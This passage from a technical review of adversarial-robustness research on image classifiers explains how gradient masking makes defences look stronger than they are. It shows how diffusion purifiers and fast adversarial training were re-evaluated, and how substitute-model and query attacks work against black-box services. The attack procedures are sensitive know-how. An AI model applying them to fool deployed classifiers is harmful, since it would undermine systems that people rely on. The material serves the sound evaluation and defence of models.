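Athalye and colleagues counted a picture as misclassified only if the network got it wrong ten times out of ten, the strictest rule for the attacker. Networks defended by random resizing still had 0% accuracy, and those defended by stochastic activation pruning had less than 10%, because the attacks had made errors nearly certain.

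The right rule for counting a successful attack depends on what the attacker can do. Someone who can resubmit the same picture needs only one error, so if a system blocks users after ten attempts, it is reasonable to count an attack as successful when any of ten attempts causes an error. A spammer can often keep trying indefinitely, and then any nonzero chance of error is enough. A defender can classify each picture several times and take a majority vote, which makes rare errors harmless but multiplies the computation. The any-of-ten rule also counts errors the attack didn't cause, so an evaluator has to apply it to unaltered pictures too before attributing the loss of accuracy to the attack.

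### Going back through a long loop

Purifiers rely on a *generative model*, a network trained to model what ordinary pictures look like. Many of them run a loop that adjusts the picture a little at a time until it is plausible under the model. By the chain rule, the gradient through the loop is the product of the derivatives of all its steps. Over 200 steps, a factor of 0.9 per step shrinks the gradient to less than a billionth of its original size, while a factor of 1.1 makes it about 190 million times larger.

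A purifier shrinks the gradient in some directions and enlarges it in others, so the final gradient may reflect only the few directions that grew fastest. Scaling the gradient back up doesn't correct this, because it multiplies every direction by the same factor. The software also has to store the intermediate values of every step, and often runs out of memory.

A vanished gradient can be correct. In a simple example, each picture has two pixels, which always have the same brightness if the picture is natural. A perfect purifier replaces each pixel with the average of the two. If the attacker brightens one pixel and darkens the other by the same amount, the purifier undoes the change, so the derivative in that direction really is zero. But if the attacker brightens both equally, the result is another natural picture, and the purifier leaves it unchanged.

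This suggests searching only among pictures that the purifier would not change. Athalye and colleagues call this method *reparameterisation*. If g is the purifier, the attacker finds a differentiable function h such that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z, and then adjusts z to fool the classifier on h(z). In the two-pixel example, h(z) is the picture with both pixels set to z. The attacker backpropagates through h once and does not need to differentiate through the loop.

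### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Song and colleagues based PixelDefend on the idea that adversarial examples are improbable images. The defence uses a generative model to look for the most probable image within the perturbation budget of the input, and classifies that instead. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031, they reported 46% accuracy when the defence was used with an ordinary classifier. They considered it impractical to attack the whole system because the gradients vanish and take a lot of computation.

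Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid differentiating through the loop, replacing PixelDefend with the identity function on the backward pass. This approximation is reasonable because PixelDefend never changes the image by more than the budget. The attack reduced accuracy to 9%. Putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier added no robustness.

Samangouei and colleagues built Defense-GAN around a *generator*, which turns a list of random numbers into a picture of a handwritten digit. The defence searches for the list whose picture is closest to the input, starting from several random points, and classifies that picture. They attacked the defence by differentiating through the search, and fooled the most vulnerable version on only 30% of digits and the strongest on under 5%. They set no limit on the size of the change, so an attacker could have replaced the digit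 with a different one. The low success rates were therefore a sign that the gradients had failed to guide the attack.

Athalye and colleagues first attacked an ideal version of the defence, using reparameterisation with h = G. They looked for a z that minimised

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · loss(G(z))

where a low loss means that the classifier gives a wrong answer. The search always succeeded, in under a minute per digit. The changes it needed were about 1.46 times as large as on an undefended classifier.

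These examples did not fool the real Defense-GAN. Its search is imperfect, and when it receives a picture that the generator can produce exactly, it often settles on a slightly different one. Some of the defence's protection therefore came from the search not working as intended. Athalye and colleagues then switched to BPDA and fooled the defence on 45% of digits, leaving 55% accuracy. They found that seven defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and Defense-GAN was the only one of these they did not break completely. The remaining accuracy could come from real robustness or from the attack's poor approximation of the search, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. The result covers only MNIST, because Samangouei and colleagues had not claimed that the defence worked on CIFAR-10.

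### Purifying with a diffusion model

A *diffusion model* learns to turn noise into pictures. During training, a fixed process adds more and more noise to real pictures, and a network learns to reverse the process one small step at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used such a model as a defence called DiffPure:

1. Take the possibly altered picture x and add a moderate amount of random noise.
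2. Run the denoising steps to remove the noise.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The first step computes

x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

where t* sets the amount of noise and α falls as t* rises. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues stopped a tenth of the way to pure noise, where α is about 0.9. On the usual scale for these models, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 41 brightness levels, compared with a perturbation of at most 8.

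That comparison makes the noise look more effective than it is. The single unit from the second section has 3,072 inputs and an average weight of 0.01. After the picture shrinks slightly, the attacker's perturbation would shift the unit's sum by about 0.91. The much larger noise would typically shift it by only 0.09, because random changes mostly cancel. Nie and colleagues proved that clean and attacked pictures become harder to tell apart as the noise increases, but not that this much noise makes them indistinguishable. Whether the perturbation survives depends largely on the denoiser. With too much noise, the denoiser might produce a clean picture of something else.

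DiffPure works with an existing classifier and needs no examples of the attack it is meant to stop. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, its reported accuracy under AutoAttack was 70.64%, compared with 65.24% for the best similar network trained adversarially without extra data. Under a different kind of attack, which bends the picture slightly, its accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 4.8% for a network trained against per-pixel changes.

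Nie and colleagues also tested a deterministic version of the same denoising process. Robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, although accuracy on ordinary pictures rose slightly. They took this as evidence that randomness protects the classifier, but it could equally mean that randomness had weakened the attack.

### Recomputing the gradient

Backpropagation through dozens of denoising steps needed too much memory, so Nie and colleagues used the *adjoint method*, which treats denoising as a continuous process and finds the gradient by solving a second equation backwards along the same path. This method doesn't store the intermediate values, and the gradient would be exact if the numerical solver made no errors.

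Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, suspected that the solver's errors mattered. For the gradient only, they replaced the denoising process with one that removes the same total noise in fewer steps, and backpropagated through it directly. They ran PGD on 512 images for 200 iterations, with 20 draws per step. DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% when the attack used adjoint gradients and 46.84% when it used gradients from the shorter process.

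The optimiser also made a large difference. With the shorter process, AutoAttack left accuracy at 63.60%, nearly 17 points higher than plain PGD with EOT did. This is probably because Auto-PGD, one of AutoAttack's components, compares losses to decide when to halve its step size and which point to return to. When the defence is random, a point may have the highest recorded loss only because of chance.

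BPDA did worst, leaving 81.45%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes this to the larger, structured changes that diffusion purifiers make even to clean pictures, which the identity approximates poorly. The identity is a good stand-in for blurring and JPEG compression because they hardly change a clean picture.

Relying on BPDA could even lead a designer to weaken a defence. GDMP, another diffusion purifier, guides the denoiser back towards the input so that the purified picture keeps its content. Lee and Kim tested two versions of this guidance. Under BPDA, accuracy stayed between 74% and 76% with or without guidance. Under PGD with better gradients, accuracy was 38.44% without guidance, 24.06% with one version and 6.88% with the other. Guidance helps on ordinary pictures, but it seems to preserve the attacker's changes along with the content.

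Lee and Kim also contradicted a claim that DiffPure improves adversarially trained classifiers. Under PGD, one such classifier had 69.03% accuracy on its own and 58.24% when a diffusion purifier processed its inputs first.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a separate re-evaluation that put DiffPure at 45.83%, close to Lee and Kim's 46.84%. But *ADBM* (2024) objects that the shorter process doesn't give the full gradient, so 46.84% could still be too high.

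### Errors in the exact gradients

*Gradient checkpointing* makes it possible to compute the full gradient without running out of memory. It stores only the image passed from each denoising step to the next, then reruns each step from its stored image during the backward pass to recover the other values. This takes more time but, in principle, gives the same gradient as ordinary backpropagation. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used this method with EOT and found that both DiffPure and GDMP did worse than their designers had claimed.

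Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, examined the code behind such attacks and found that the supposedly exact gradients were often wrong. Among the faults they describe are these:

- A common software library rounded the time of each denoising step, so the rerun could call the denoiser at slightly different times from the original run.
- The rerun did not always repeat the same random noise. This hardly matters for DiffPure, but it can bias the gradient for purifiers whose guidance depends on the noise.
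- The software ignored the path from the input to the loss through the guidance. That guidance is often itself a gradient, so the attack needs second derivatives, which standard software leaves out unless the user asks for them.
- Attacks used few draws per step, because standard tools processed them one at a time.

MimicDiffusion, the clearest example, generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so an attack that leaves the guidance path out of its gradient calculation gets no meaningful gradient. Its reported robust accuracy was 92.67%. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing path and tested 128 random draws per picture. They measured robust accuracy of 25.78% under a majority vote, and 2.73% when a single error among the 128 draws counted as a successful attack.

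For DiffPure, they repeated the evaluation from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, which purifies the attack's final picture 20 times and counts a failure if any of the 20 is misclassified. Their gradients lowered robust accuracy by 25 points, to 30.86%. For GDMP, they lowered it by 30 points, to 10.55%. When they counted only one purification of each picture, DiffPure kept 48.05%, close to Lee and Kim's figure. So correcting the gradients mattered, but much of the further fall below Lee and Kim's result came from the stricter counting.

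The next table separates the two effects on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and ten purifications per image. Both attacks come from Kassis and colleagues' comparison.

| Defence and attack | Correct all ten times | Correct by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, no attack | 89.06% | 91.02% |
| DiffPure, BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| DiffPure, corrected gradients | 17.19% | 39.45% |
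| GDMP, no attack | 91.80% | 92.19% |
| GDMP, BPDA | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| GDMP, corrected gradients | 7.03% | 16.80% |

Random errors alone can't explain the low figures in the first column, because without an attack DiffPure was still right all ten times on 89% of pictures. An earlier attack from the DiffHammer paper, which used supposedly exact gradients, had left DiffPure at 36.91% under the same rule. That is higher than the result for BPDA, and an exact gradient should rarely do worse than a crude approximation, so there was reason to suspect an error.

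Kassis and colleagues tested only 256 pictures per dataset, so the 39.45% figure has a margin of error of about six points either way. That is small compared with the gap between 39.45% and 70.64%, though the two figures use different classifiers and counting rules. On ImageNet, with an attack budget of 4/255, DiffPure with majority voting scored between 30% and 33%.

They also present a theorem that, in their view, refutes the principle behind diffusion purification. It holds that an attack with correct gradients steers the denoiser into producing images that the classifier gets wrong. The attack doesn't change the denoiser's weights, but accounts for how its output depends on the input. The theorem explains why attacking the whole system can work, but the experiments have to show how often an attack succeeds within a given budget.

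### What remains of the defence

In their introduction, Kassis and colleagues claim that their methods bring the robustness of diffusion purification down to about 0%. This refers to a different attack, which spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels so that the defence's noise is less likely to hide them. Even with majority voting, it left at most 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.39% on ImageNet. However, it limits the change with a measure of visual similarity, not a per-pixel budget. It therefore doesn't refute DiffPure's claim for 8/255, for which 39.45% under majority voting is the relevant result. It does weaken the argument that purification handles unfamiliar attacks well. (Adversarial training didn't help either. With an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure, accuracy was 0.78%.)

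Diffusion purification seems to offer some protection under the per-pixel budget, but less than adversarial training. In Lee and Kim's tests, an adversarially trained network the same size as DiffPure's classifier was 66.01% accurate under PGD, compared with 46.84% for DiffPure. DiffPure was more accurate on unaltered pictures, with 90.07% against 87.51%. Nie and colleagues acknowledged that purification is too slow for real-time use, and a majority vote requires several purifications per picture.

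Researchers have mostly answered the re-evaluations with new purifiers. Lee and Kim's purifies each picture eight times, starting with small amounts of noise, and they reported a robust accuracy of 55.82% on CIFAR-10. Eight purifications make the loop much longer, so they had to attack it with an approximate gradient, and its real robustness may be lower. *NADD* (2026) proposes amplifying the noise. Talluri (2026) writes in *AUTO-ART*, a review of robustness testing, that diffusion purification has collapsed, but bases this on the results of Kassis and colleagues rather than a new test.

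*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* notes that researchers still disagree about how an evaluation should treat randomness. Some variants avoid the problem with a proven guarantee, but Kassis and colleagues point out that these guarantees cover only small changes and can require thousands of runs per picture. They suggest that future defences make the purifier follow random dynamics that the attacker doesn't know. A white-box attacker knows the probabilities behind every random choice, so the claim for a defence that has to keep them secret would be weaker than the one made for DiffPure.

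## Can ordinary training produce misleading gradients?

Training can give a fully differentiable network misleading gradients, even without rounding, random resizing, purification loops or similar components that an evaluator could find in the defence's code. This happens most easily when the training includes an attack.

### Training against an attack

*Adversarial training* generates adversarial examples against a network as it learns and trains it to classify them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM in 2014. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, state the goal in its usual form:

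min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

The inner part finds the most damaging permitted change δ to each picture, and the outer part adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the changed pictures. As in evaluation, an attack has to approximate the maximum. For each batch, the software attacks the current network and then takes a normal training step on the changed pictures. Ten steps of PGD make training roughly ten times slower, so many researchers have tried to use FGSM's single step instead.

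When a network trains on examples from an attack, the loss can fall because the network becomes robust or because the attack gets worse at finding damaging changes. Suppose an attacker can move a picture along one line by t brightness steps, where t is between −8 and 8, and the network misclassifies it from t = 5 onwards. The loss slopes upwards at t = 0, so FGSM jumps to t = 8 and finds the mistake. Training could correct the mistake, or it could change the loss so that it falls slightly between t = 0 and t = 1 before rising again. FGSM would then jump to t = −8, where the network classifies the picture correctly, and the training loss would be low even though the mistake remained.

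### Single-step training on ImageNet

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, call this second outcome a degenerate minimum and found it in Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier. Kurakin and colleagues had trained the network against a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The table shows how often each attack caused an error with a budget of 16/256.

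| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Trained on single-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Single step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Single step, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random step, then single step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The trained network looked almost immune to the single-step attack, but examples made on a different network fooled it more often than examples made with its own gradients. This should not happen if those gradients are useful.

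The attack in the last row uses half the budget for a random change to every pixel and the other half for a gradient step. In the one-dimensional example, a random move to t = 4 gets past the dent, and the slope there leads to t = 8. On the trained network, this attack worked better than two gradient steps, so the gradient at the original picture was a worse guide than a random direction.

The trained network's gradients had an average length of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary network, so they had not vanished. They pointed the wrong way, however, and the similarity between the perturbations from single-step and multi-step attacks fell from 0.13 to 0.02 (where 1 means the same direction). Single-step perturbations made on the trained network were also less effective against undefended networks. Training had therefore both taught the network to recognise the attack's examples and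 weakened the attack itself.

To fix this, Tramèr and colleagues took some of the training examples from other, fixed networks, since changing the trained network's weights can't weaken those examples. This *ensemble adversarial training* cut the worst error rate under transferred attacks from 40.8% to 33.4% for Inception v3. It also reduced the masking, and an attack with two gradient steps now did better than one with a random step followed by a gradient step. However, white-box attacks with several steps, or with a random first step, still succeeded about as often as before.

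### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues revisited FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and found that its success depended on small details. They tested each network using 50-step PGD with ten restarts and the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Training attack | Unaltered pictures | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, step of 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
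| FGSM from a random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

FGSM training took about 12 minutes, compared with 69 for PGD training with the same speedups. Wong and colleagues named the failure in the first and fourth rows *catastrophic overfitting*, in which the network gains some robustness early in training and then suddenly loses it. Stopping plain FGSM training before the collapse gave 38.86% accuracy under PGD attack.

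*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes one collapse. Around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone who monitored only FGSM accuracy would have thought that robustness had doubled. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so FGSM's single step had been nearly as effective as PGD's multiple steps.

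Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps by making the training examples more varied, because plain FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD to move every pixel by the full budget too. Training on these examples gave 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so the reduced variety did not hurt robustness.

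Their explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation smaller. A pixel that starts at +5/255 and steps by −10/255 ends at −5/255, short of the −8/255 limit. With a step of 10/255, the whole perturbation is typically as long as one that moves every pixel by about 7/255, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. They then trained with plain FGSM, using a step of 7/255 and no random start. With early stopping, this gave 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. The explanation also accounts for the failure at 16/255, because a step of twice the budget takes every pixel to its limit wherever it starts.

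A random start only postpones the collapse in robust accuracy. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, it raised the largest workable perturbation budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes instead that a random start lets the network recover after each collapse. It replaced the random start with a few batches of PGD training whenever a collapse occurred, and the network recovered each time and ended up robust. This is good evidence that brief PGD training repairs a collapse, but not that random starts work the same way. The result with a shorter step and no randomness fits Andriushchenko and Flammarion's account better.

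To measure how nearly linear the loss is within the budget, Andriushchenko and Flammarion used *gradient alignment*, the average of

cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))

over pictures x and random changes η within the budget. It is 1 if the loss is linear and about 0 if the two gradients are nearly at right angles. During the collapse, it dropped sharply. They found that this can happen even in a network with a single convolutional layer, where one filter can make the loss highly nonlinear near the data.

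Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for low alignment to the training loss. It prevented catastrophic overfitting at larger budgets too, and brought FGSM training close to ten-step PGD training. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, also penalise properties that distinguish networks with masked gradients from robust ones, and report results comparable to multi-step training.

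### TRADES

More steps make the shortcut harder to find, but don't rule it out. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training by Zhang and colleagues, minimises

L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL(f(x), f(x + δ))

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's probabilities for the altered picture differ from those for the original. A larger β gives more weight to robustness.

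In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained the same network repeatedly on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, using a ten-step attack and changing only the random seed. One normal run had a robust accuracy of 24.41% under ten steps of PGD and 20.27% under AutoAttack. Another run had 28.72% under PGD but only 10.42% under AutoAttack. Most of that difference came from the black-box attack Square, which by itself reduced accuracy to 12.15%.

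Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square. At a learning rate of 0.1, the number of unstable runs out of ten depended heavily on β and the batch size:

| β | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Smaller learning rates helped at a β of 3. The problem was rarer on CIFAR-10, where it affected one of six runs at a β of 1 and none at 3 or 6. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't fully trust plain TRADES as a baseline. That seems fair for low values of β, but their results give little reason to doubt networks trained with a β of 6 and large batches.

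To detect masking during training, they used the *first-order stationary condition* (FOSC), which calculates how much further the loss could rise within the budget if the gradient at the attack's final point stayed constant. A value of zero means that, by this estimate, no allowed change would raise the loss further. In unstable runs, the value rose sharply while PGD accuracy barely changed. In some epochs, the network classified attacked training images more accurately than unaltered ones.

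Some runs recovered on their own after a large training step. Li and colleagues imitated this by adding noise to the first ten batches of an epoch whenever FOSC was too high in the previous epoch. For the seeds that had been unstable, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.92% to 19.99%, which is about the same as in normal runs.

Their procedure also rules out saving a network from an epoch with high FOSC. This may account for part of the improvement, because the usual practice of keeping the network with the highest PGD accuracy favours epochs in which masking has inflated that accuracy. The noise itself also seemed to have an effect, since FOSC returned to normal after they added it in the run they describe in detail.

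### Training with differential privacy

Masking can also appear when training includes no attack. Differentially private training limits how much any one example can influence the weights, so that an outsider can learn little about the training data. It clips each example's weight gradient to a maximum length C and adds random noise with a standard deviation of σC. Tursynbek and colleagues found that some settings also seemed to make networks more robust.

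*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* tested this on MNIST. With σ = 2 and C = 10, PGD's success rate against a small convolutional network stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%. The *boundary attack*, which uses only the predicted class, starts from a misclassified picture and moves it gradually closer to the original. Within a Euclidean distance of 1, it fooled the private network on 98.3% of digits and an ordinary network on 19.1%. The private network was therefore much easier to fool, although it had looked more robust under PGD. PGD did not stall on another architecture trained with the same settings.

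The study also used settings chosen to mask gradients while keeping accuracy fairly high. The Carlini and Wagner attack needed a distance of 1.34 to 1.82 to fool three networks with these settings, compared with 1.20 for the ordinary network, so this attack also made them look more robust. But the boundary attack fooled them on 80.7% to 95.3% of digits within a distance of 1.

Most of the gradients inside these networks were zero, and the rest were extremely large. The study doesn't establish why, but it cites earlier work suggesting that private training can make the outputs of ReLU units explode, which might explain the large values.

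### A denoiser in front of a classifier

*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) describes the most extreme case, in which a standard denoising network, DnCNN, was placed in front of an existing classifier. DnCNN consists of convolutional layers and a skip connection, which carries the input directly to the output so that the layers only have to compute a correction. Every part is differentiable, and designers normally use skip connections to help gradients pass through deep networks.

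Boytsov and colleagues froze the classifier and trained only the denoiser, using adversarial training with PGD. They used a tiny learning rate, around 10⁻⁶, and trained for at most one epoch, whereas a robust CIFAR classifier typically needs dozens. The combined network kept the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images. The method worked every time they tried it, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and with several types of classifier.

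They also built *randomised ensembles*, which pick one of three networks at random each time they process a picture. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for one type of classifier, ResNet-18, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The BPDA attack uses gradients from the classifier alone, and they ran it only where ordinary PGD had failed.

| Attack | One network | One, with denoiser | Three at random | Three at random, with denoisers |
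|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| PGD | 0% | 88% | 2% | 89% |
| Square | 1% | 1% | 76% | 74% |
| PGD with BPDA | – | 0% | – | 3% |

The denoiser blocked PGD but not Square. Random selection blocked Square, probably because Square compares outputs before and after a change to the input, and a difference could also come from a switch of network. PGD still succeeded despite the switching because the three classifiers had the same architecture and one perturbation could fool them all. An ensemble with denoisers resisted both attacks, although it was no harder to fool than an undefended classifier.

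The gap between apparent and real robustness was even wider when the classifiers had first gone through adversarial training with a small budget of 2/255. Boytsov and colleagues tested an ensemble of three, with denoisers, on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255. Its accuracy was 94.4% without an attack and 90.8% under AutoAttack. (They used AutoAttack's version for randomised defences, which includes EOT, and added Square because that version leaves it out.)

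Their simple adaptive attack ran Auto-PGD on the classifiers without the denoisers, then gave the resulting images to the complete ensemble. Accuracy fell to 18.2%, and a better attack might lower it further.

Boytsov and colleagues give three main reasons for blaming gradient masking:

- As the budget grew, accuracy under gradient attacks declined slowly and never reached zero, even at a budget of 1, which lets the attacker replace the whole picture.
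- Attacks without gradients often did better than gradient attacks. On ordinary adversarially trained networks, estimating the gradient from outputs worked less well than computing it. It left one such network at 53%, compared with 42% for standard PGD.
- Attacks that bypassed the denoiser succeeded almost completely against classifiers with standard training.

They also checked for numerical errors. No gradient was infinite or undefined, and only 10% to 30% of the values were close to zero, much as in an ordinary network. This rules out the underflow that made gradient attacks fail against defensive distillation. The largest values were 10 to 100 times more extreme than in an ordinary network.

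AutoAttack can work against random ensembles when the gradients are useful. One ensemble combined three different architectures without denoisers, adversarially trained at 2/255. Its accuracy was 64% under standard PGD and 29% under AutoAttack. The three networks averaged 30% accuracy when PGD attacked them separately.

The study doesn't work out how the denoiser spoils the gradient, but a function can stay very close to its input and still have a misleading slope. Take

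h(x) = x + 0.001 · sin(5000x)

The function x + 0.001 sin(5000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, about a quarter of a brightness step. Its slope is 1 + 5cos(5000x), which ranges from −4 to 6 and is negative at about 44% of points. The ripple would hardly affect a classifier's output, but it would often make an attack move the pixel the wrong way. Something similar would explain both the extreme gradients and the success of BPDA, which ignores the ripple. It would also explain why so little training was enough, since a tiny adjustment to the denoiser can disrupt the PGD attack used in training even though it can't make a frozen classifier robust.

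### Why researchers trust multi-step training

The denoisers and the unstable TRADES networks were both trained against multi-step attacks, so a strong training attack doesn't guarantee real robustness. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) claims more broadly that multi-step training still suffers from the degenerate minimum. Later attempts to break the networks provide evidence against this claim.

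Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences in 2018 and found signs of obfuscated gradients in all but two, both forms of adversarial training. The multi-step training of Madry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, and the method of Na and colleagues kept 15% with a budget of 0.015. Madry and colleagues had already run all the checks for masking that Athalye and colleagues recommended, and their network also held up well under AutoAttack in the earlier comparison of step sizes.

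Andriushchenko and Flammarion add that nobody had broken the larger networks in public challenges, and that researchers had formally verified the robustness of some small ones. Verification is stronger evidence because it proves that no adversarial example exists within the budget. Results on MNIST are weaker evidence, though, because, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, turning every pixel black or white gives similar robustness without adversarial training.

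RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In 2024, Boytsov and colleagues listed its best CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255 as 66.6% for networks trained only on the original data and 71.1% for those trained with extra data. The best results were 42.7% on CIFAR-100 and, at a budget of 4/255, 59.6% on ImageNet. Boytsov and colleagues describe adversarial training as arguably the only reliable defence, but say it lacks theoretical guarantees.

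These scores may still be somewhat too high. Talluri reports that a newer attack, margin decomposition, did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks. The scores also apply only to attacks that limit how much each pixel changes. Athalye and colleagues note that training on such changes gives limited robustness to attacks whose limit uses a different measure of distance.

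## What can an attacker do without usable gradients?

An attacker without usable gradients can still give the network an image and look at its output. Each such request is called a *query*. *Score-based* attacks need the network's score for every class, while *decision-based* attacks need only the predicted class. Both usually require far more runs of the network than following a gradient does, and the attacker can avoid some of those runs by calculating gradients on another network.

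### Training a copy

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *On the Integrity of Deep Learning Oracles*, trained a second network to imitate the target and attacked the imitation. Their attacker sees only labels and works as follows:

1. Collect a few suitable pictures, such as ten of each digit.
2. Query the target for their labels.
3. Train a network of any suitable design, the *substitute*, on those labels.
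4. Create new pictures near the existing ones, and return to step 2.
5. After several rounds, run an ordinary gradient attack on the substitute and give the results to the target.

The new pictures in step 4 come from

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_c(x))

where F_c is the substitute's output for the class c that the target assigned to x, and λ is typically 0.1. The substitute's answer changes fastest in these directions, so the target's labels there help to locate the boundary between classes. Each round doubles the collection, which takes 100 pictures to 6,400 after six rounds.

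Papernot and colleagues tested this on MetaMind, an online service that trained a digit classifier for them and returned only its labels. Starting from 150 MNIST digits and using FGSM with a budget of 0.3, they fooled the classifier on 84.24% of the test digits. Starting from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, they fooled it on 78.72%. The two substitutes were 81.20% and 67.00% accurate, but the attack only needs them to have roughly the same weaknesses as the target. 800 queries were enough to fool classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google at rates of 96.19% and 88.94%, respectively.

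The substitute's gradients had the same sign as the target's more often than chance would explain, especially in the middle of the picture, where the digit is. Substitutes whose examples transferred less well also had fewer pixels where the signs usually agreed.

### Where the term "gradient masking" comes from

The same paper introduced the term *gradient masking* for defences that build a model without useful gradients. One example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a picture by finding the most similar training pictures. Papernot and colleagues argued that hiding the directions in which a model is sensitive does not make it less sensitive, and that an attacker can find those directions by other means.

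They tested the argument on MNIST networks trained on FGSM examples. The table shows how often FGSM fooled each network, first using the network's own gradients and then using those of a substitute model.

| Training budget | Attack budget | Own gradients | Substitute's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

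In the first two rows, an attacker with an imperfect copy of the target did better than one with full access to it. Every example that transfers successfully is an image within the perturbation budget that the target misclassifies. The attacker with full access had failed to find these examples by following the target's gradients. The substitute learns about the decision boundary from the labels, and nothing in its training shrinks its gradients.

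Defensive distillation gave the same result. FGSM failed when it used the distilled network's gradients, but succeeded through a substitute at all three temperatures tested. (Carlini and Wagner's transfer attack on distilled networks, described earlier, didn't need the target's labels to build its substitute.)

Transfer failed against the network trained with a budget of 0.3. Papernot and colleagues concluded that training on larger changes prevents the black-box attack, but their figures make this uncertain. At an attack budget of 0.4, the target's gradients produced adversarial examples for 29.56% of the digits and the substitute for only 10.30%, so transfer missed many examples that existed. It could have missed some at 0.3 too. The low figure for direct attacks at 0.3 doesn't rule this out, because FGSM is a single-step attack, and single-step training can make it fail even when adversarial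 examples exist.

### A better copy

The success of a transfer attack depends on how closely the two networks resemble each other. The denoising defence from the first section looked robust because its original evaluation used adversarial examples made on the undefended classifier, and the denoiser changed which images the system misclassified. Uesato and colleagues broke the defence by running PGD on the denoiser and classifier as a single network.

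Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, built a closer copy of the target for an attacker who can see its logits. They added random noise of several strengths to the images they wanted to attack, then trained the substitute to reproduce the target's logits on the noisy versions. Logits shift slightly even when the label stays the same, so they contain information about the slope around each image. Hashemi and colleagues then ran the Carlini and Wagner attack on the substitute, testing each candidate on the target.

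They tried this on an adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding. With four substitutes, they fooled it on all 100 pictures they tested, with changes averaging 2.79 in Euclidean length. The label-based method of Papernot and colleagues fooled it on 7%, with changes averaging 3.40.

The improvement took about 320,000 queries to train the four substitutes, compared with fewer than 10,000 for the label-based method. The result doesn't contradict the 30% accuracy that such a network kept under BPDA, because Hashemi and colleagues set no limit on how much each pixel could change. A change of length 2.79 is as long as one that moves every number in the picture by about 13 brightness steps, well over the usual budget of 8.

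### Measuring the slope through queries

An attacker who can see scores can also estimate the target's gradient directly. The simplest way is to move one pixel up and down by a small amount h and compare the losses:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

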